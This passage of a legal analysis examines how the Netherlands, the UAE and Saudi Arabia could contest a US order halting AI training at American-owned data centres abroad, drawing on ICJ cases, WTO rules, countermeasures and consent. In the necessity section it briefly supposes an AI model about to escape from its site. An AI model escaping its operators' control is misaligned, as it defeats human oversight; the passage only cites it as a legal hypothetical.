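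The International Court of Justice's *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023) is the best guide to how the judges would read the treaty. Congress had let victims of terrorism collect their US court judgments against Iran from companies owned by the Iranian state, and a 2012 presidential order had frozen the property of the Iranian government and Iranian financial institutions. Iran sued under a similar 1955 friendship treaty, and the Court found that the United States had breached several of its articles.

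The judges applied the incorporation test strictly. They refused to consider Iran's claims for one Belgian and two British companies with Iranian names and owners, because the companies had been formed in neither Iran nor the United States. On that reasoning, American ownership would not make the Eemshaven company American.

But friendship treaties mainly protect companies that do business in the other country, and the Dutch company is in the Netherlands. The Iranian treaty banned unreasonable measures without any territorial limit, whereas Article VI of the Dutch treaty protects only rights and interests "within its territories", meaning those of the state that takes the measure. Iran's victory on this point therefore does not directly apply to the Dutch treaty.

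The Dutch government would have to rely on Article I. According to the text in Expatax's *Dutch American Friendship Treaty (DAFT)*, that article promises "fair and equitable treatment" to the other country's companies "at all times" and mentions no territory. The Court has accepted that fair and equitable treatment can include protection against unreasonable measures. The United States would reply that reading Article I so broadly makes the territorial limit in Article VI pointless. That is a good reply, though a Dutch lawyer could answer that the drafters put a territorial limit in Article VI and left it out of Article I.

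Iran made the same argument about missing limits in a second case, over the sanctions that President Trump restored in 2018. In the International Court of Justice's *1955 Treaty of Amity (Judgment)* (2021), the judges left the treaty's territorial scope to a later stage, but held that a measure does not fall outside the treaty merely because it directly targets companies from third countries. Whether the treaty covers a measure depends on the measure's reach and actual effects.

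### Freedom of commerce

A claim based on trade avoids much of this difficulty. Article I also provides for freedom of commerce between the territories of the two countries. The Eemshaven company sells computing to its parent in California, so a halt order would interrupt a Dutch export to the United States. The judges in *Certain Iranian Assets* read "commerce" to cover more than goods, and accepted that a legal prohibition can obstruct it just as a physical barrier can.

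This claim could succeed where an argument about corporate nationality would fail. In the second Iranian case, the United States argued that most of its sanctions fell outside the treaty because they concerned trade between Iran and third countries. It did not extend that objection to its withdrawal of licences that had allowed Americans to trade with Iran, though it reserved the right to argue later that the treaty did not cover this either. A Dutch lawyer could cite that omission to argue that an order for an American company to stop buying can also breach the treaty. If so, the Netherlands could complain about an order addressed only to the parent, and could also complain in arrangement D, where a Dutch operator loses an American customer.

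The claim has two weaknesses. It would not help an operator that sold its computing to a Dutch laboratory, because that trade does not reach the United States. The Dutch clause also promises freedom of commerce "in accordance with the provisions of the present Treaty", a phrase the Iranian clause lacked. The United States could argue that this phrase leaves the Dutch clause with little force of its own.

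### Reasonableness and security

Even if the treaty applies, a fair-treatment claim requires the Netherlands to show that the order was unreasonable. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, the International Court of Justice asked whether a measure had a legitimate public purpose and an appropriate relationship to that purpose, and whether its harm was manifestly excessive. The regulator makes the initial judgment about what is needed, and a challenger must bring concrete facts. The American laws in that case failed this test because they made companies pay judgments from cases they could not join, over events in which they had apparently played no part.

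A halt order against one model at one site is much narrower. A short pause, backed by test results, would probably pass. The Netherlands would have a stronger case if the United States had ordered the company to destroy the weights when a pause would have been enough, or had kept the machines idle for a year for a test that takes a week.

The United States would also rely on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests". The Iranian treaty contained the same words, and the judges decided for themselves whether the measure was necessary rather than accepting American assertions. They noted that the reasons given in the 2012 order concerned banking practices and did not mention security.

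That ruling is of limited help to the Dutch, because a protocol to their treaty adds that "each Party determines, according to its own best judgment" which measures its security requires. In *Certain Iranian Assets* the Court distinguished an earlier case between Djibouti and France, where the treaty let a state refuse legal assistance if it *considered* that its security was at risk. Such wording gives a state much wider discretion, and the Dutch protocol is closer to that wording than to the Iranian treaty's. The Netherlands could still argue that the United States had acted in bad faith, for instance if US officials had said that they wanted the data centre moved to Texas. The protocol also says that the exception is not meant for "unduly prolonged departures" from the treaty, so a permanent ban would be harder to defend than a pause.

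The United States could not easily use the separate exception for regulating arms production, even if it called the model a weapon. The Court limited the version in the US treaty with Iran to a state's own production and to arms trade between the two countries.

### What a judgment would be worth

A state that brings a claim for an injury to its company must normally wait until the company has tried the local courts. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, the International Court of Justice excused Iran from this requirement because American judges apply a later act of Congress even where it conflicts with an earlier treaty. If Congress authorised halt orders, the Dutch government could probably bring a claim to the Court without waiting for the company to sue in American courts.

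A host state would still wait a long time for a judgment. Iran filed its case in June 2016 and won in March 2023, and the International Court of Justice left the amount of compensation for later. The court can order interim measures sooner. In Iran's second case it ordered them on 3 October 2018, eleven weeks after Iran applied, but some training runs are shorter than that.

On the same day, the United States gave notice that it was ending the treaty. In the first case, the judges later rejected Iran's request for an order to stop the breaches, since the obligation no longer existed, but held that Iran was entitled to compensation. Either party to the Dutch treaty can end it with one year's notice, so a slow case could finish the same way, with a payment for idle machines and lost contracts. The money would also be hard to collect, because the UN Security Council enforces the Court's judgments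 and the United States has a veto there.

### Investment treaties

Investment treaties give a host state almost no basis for a claim against the United States, because they protect foreign investors against the state where they have invested. In arrangement B the investor is American, so such a treaty would protect it against the Netherlands. The United States also has no modern investment treaty with Finland, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia.

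A host with such a treaty, like Poland, would face the same problem as a group of Canadian cattle farmers whose claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement failed in 2008. The farmers brought the claim after the United States closed the border to their cattle over mad cow disease. The arbitrators dismissed it because the farmers had no investments in the United States. A claim by a company that owned a data centre only in Poland would fail for the same reason.

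### The World Trade Organization

The EU conducts trade disputes for its members, so it would bring any complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on behalf of Finland or the Netherlands. It brought a similar complaint in May 1996 over the Helms-Burton Act, which the United States had passed that March. The Act let Americans sue foreign companies that used property Cuba had confiscated from them, and barred those companies' executives from the United States. The EU argued that the American measures broke the rules on trade in goods and services. The United States replied that the dispute concerned foreign policy and security, which were not for the WTO to judge.

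The EU's complaint set no precedent because no panel ruled on it, but it gave the EU bargaining power and more than twenty years of relief from the lawsuits. The EU suspended the case in April 1997 in return for American promises to hold back the lawsuits and seek changes to the visa rule, and the case lapsed a year later. The lawsuits stayed on hold until President Trump allowed them in May 2019.

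To challenge a halt order, the EU would rely on the General Agreement on Trade in Services, under which the United States has opened its market for computer services. In 2005, in a case Antigua brought over online gambling, the WTO's appeal judges held that a complete ban on a service from abroad can count as a quota of zero. The EU could argue that a ban on buying training runs from Europe is also a quota of zero. The United States would answer that it had set a safety rule, not a quota, and that the rule applied equally to sites in the United States. That answer would be strong unless officials had halted only foreign sites.

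The agreement's security exception covers action that a state "considers necessary" in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States says that no panel may review a state's use of the exception. Panels have rejected that view since 2019, and in 2022 one rejected the US security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because it found no such emergency. A disagreement with a NATO ally about a model's risks may not count as an emergency either. The exception for measures necessary to protect human life would suit a halt order better, because it requires a real danger and the absence of arbitrary discrimination, but not an emergency.

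Even if a host state won at the WTO, it would not be compensated for past losses. A panel can recommend that the United States change its rule, and the WTO can authorise retaliation if the United States refuses. The United States could also keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019. A 2021 EU regulation allows the EU to retaliate in that situation.

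### Countermeasures and the Anti-Coercion Instrument

A host state can also take countermeasures without going to court. These are otherwise unlawful acts done in response to another state's breach. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, their purpose must be to make the other state comply, and they must be proportionate and as reversible as possible. The injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first.

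The 1956 treaty gives American firms a right to control and manage their Dutch companies, so a Dutch order putting the Eemshaven subsidiary under an administrator could breach it. If the US halt order were itself unlawful, the Netherlands could defend its own order as a countermeasure. An arbitration tribunal accepted a comparable countermeasure in 1978. France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal did not find the American response clearly disproportionate.

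A government that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If a court later decided that the halt order was lawful, the Netherlands would have committed the only breach. That risk is considerable because the law on orders to subsidiaries is so unsettled.

The EU has had another tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months, and the member states then decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion. If talks fail, the EU can restrict the other country's goods, services, investment or access to public contracts.

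An ordinary halt order would not qualify as coercion under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, because it puts pressure on a company rather than a government. It would qualify if the Dutch government forbade the subsidiary to comply and Washington threatened to withhold chips from the whole country until the government lifted the ban. A clearer example came in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on Finland, the Netherlands and six other European countries over Greenland. France wanted the EU to use the instrument, but Trump withdrew the threat within days.

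### Necessity

If the Netherlands proved a breach of customary law, the United States could still plead necessity, which excuses an unlawful act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the act seriously damaged an essential interest of the other state, or if the state making the plea helped to cause the peril.

A precedent from 1967 helps the United States. The Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began to spill oil. After other methods failed, Britain bombed the wreck, and no state protested. A model that was about to escape from its site would be a comparable emergency.

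A disputed forecast of danger would not establish a plea of necessity. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia, because it feared for Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in 1997 because the dangers were uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. If competent American and Dutch assessors disagreed about the risk of the AI training, the Netherlands would cite this case. It would also ask why the United States had not first tried better security at the site or a ban on releasing the model. Even if the plea succeeded, the United States might still owe compensation for the losses.

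### The host's duty to prevent harm

The United States has a better reply, which is to direct the complaint back at the host state. A state must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from causing serious harm in other countries. The United States helped establish this rule after fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. The arbitrators held Canada responsible and in 1941 imposed operating limits on the smelter. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is part of customary law.

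The duty to prevent transboundary harm applies less clearly to AI. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on that duty cover physical harm, including a low probability of disaster, but they concern activities such as running a factory or a dam. A model causes a deadly epidemic only if somebody uses it to make the pathogen. The United States could answer that the host state knows such a person probably exists, just as it knows that reservoirs are targets for sabotage.

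The duty is one of care, so a host that examined the model competently, shared its results and consulted Washington would probably have met it even if its estimate later proved wrong. A host would struggle to show that it had met the duty if it had never tested the model, or if it had seized the site and continued the run without the engineers who understood it. A government's responsibility for the danger becomes clearer as it does more to keep the training going.

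A breach by the host would allow the United States to defend the halt order as a countermeasure, if it had first asked the host to act or had no time to do so. The breach would not by itself give the United States authority over the Dutch company. Under the 2001 articles, the host must consult the other state and take its interests into account, but that state has no veto.

### What the Gulf states have agreed to

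All these disputes are much simpler if the host state agreed in advance. A state that validly consents to an act cannot later complain of it, if the act stays within the terms of that consent. The Gulf states are the obvious candidates for having given such consent, since they have accepted American conditions to get American chips.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI partnership that included the large campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the White House, the Emirati government promised to align its national security rules further with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. Saudi Arabia signed a strategic AI partnership with Washington that November. The same week, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, on condition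 that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

None of the published terms mentions stopping a training run. A promise to keep chips away from China does not amount to consent for the US government to decide what an Abu Dhabi data centre may train. The detailed licence conditions are not public and may go further.

Whatever the terms contain, the companies accepted them, and a company cannot consent for its government. The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, despite its name, is a binding agreement between two companies, Microsoft and G42, on security and the responsible use of AI. They made it when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. Both governments were closely involved, but the promises came from the companies. Microsoft said that it could enforce them through arbitration in London, which would spare Washington from relying on the Emirati courts.

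The United States might argue that Humain's promises bind Saudi Arabia because the Saudi state owns the company. *Certain Iranian Assets* weakens that argument, because the judges emphasized that a state-owned company is legally distinct from the state. The argument would be stronger if a Saudi minister had countersigned the licence conditions or promised to enforce them.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

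Saudi Arabia has considered giving much broader consent. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign law govern certain data centres in the kingdom. Analysts thought the draft would help the country obtain restricted American chips, according to Computer Weekly.

Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of hub. A private hub is for a foreign government's own use. An extended hub houses an operator that serves itself or its subscribers under the law of a "guest country". Both require an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider hosts customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state, which does not necessarily require such an agreement.

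An extended hub would be the closest fit for an American firm training its own model. If the United States became the guest country, American law would govern the operator's services with the Saudi government's formal consent, and a halt order might be part of that law. That would depend on the agreement's wording, because Saudi negotiators could accept American data protection rules but exclude orders to stop work.

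The virtual hub leaves more room for dispute. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* says that customer content there would fall under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the foreign state's courts and authorities. That content includes software and data that the customer processes, so it probably covers training code and weights. An American order to stop processing them would arguably fall within Saudi Arabia's consent to foreign jurisdiction, but an order to switch off the provider's chips would not. The foreign law must also be the law of the place where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, so American law would apply to a Delaware company's content but might not apply to its Saudi subsidiary's.

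Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers could end an arrangement to protect national security or sovereignty. But the law would continue to apply for at least 120 days after a termination, to give customers time to move their data. Al Tamimi (2025) explains that for private and extended hubs, the agreement with the guest country would set how long privileges continue. If the Saudi government withdrew its consent on the day of a halt order, that consent could therefore remain in effect until after the training run ended. The government might then rely on a general clause that protects the kingdom's sovereignty, although using it to avoid the notice period would make the scheme less attractive to foreign firms.

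Public sources suggest the draft is not yet law. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reports that it was still under review in June 2026. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), a July survey of the kingdom's new AI and data rules, does not include it among the nine instruments listed. Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation* reports no sign that the United States would become a preferred partner. For now, a US halt order at a Saudi site cannot rely on this consent.

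### A Dutch host and an Emirati host

Suppose the United States sends the same halt order to two American-owned subsidiaries, one formed in the Netherlands and one in Abu Dhabi. Under customary law, both governments can object that the company has their nationality because it was formed under their law, but they have different options for pursuing that objection.

| | Netherlands | United Arab Emirates |
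|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Can sue under the 1956 treaty | Cannot sue without new American consent |
| WTO | Complaint through the EU | Complaint in its own name |
| Trade retaliation | Through the EU, if Washington coerces the Dutch government | On its own |
| Relevant promises to Washington | No known promise about halting AI training | Closer alignment of security rules; the companies' licence conditions |

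The Emirati government would find it harder to call the order an unwelcome surprise, since it has already agreed to align its security rules more closely with Washington's. It also needs a steady supply of American chips for a campus that is still growing, and each new licence gives the Commerce Department a chance to ask for more concessions. But it can negotiate directly with the White House and has promised large investments in American data centres. It may reach a compromise faster than the Dutch, who would need support from the Commission and other member states before using trade pressure.

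Article XXV of the 1956 treaty also requires each government to allow the other an "adequate opportunity for consultation" on anything affecting the treaty, a modest right that the Dutch could use without winning in court. Abu Dhabi could ask for a similar right in its next chip agreement, such as a week's notice and access to the test results before any non-emergency halt.
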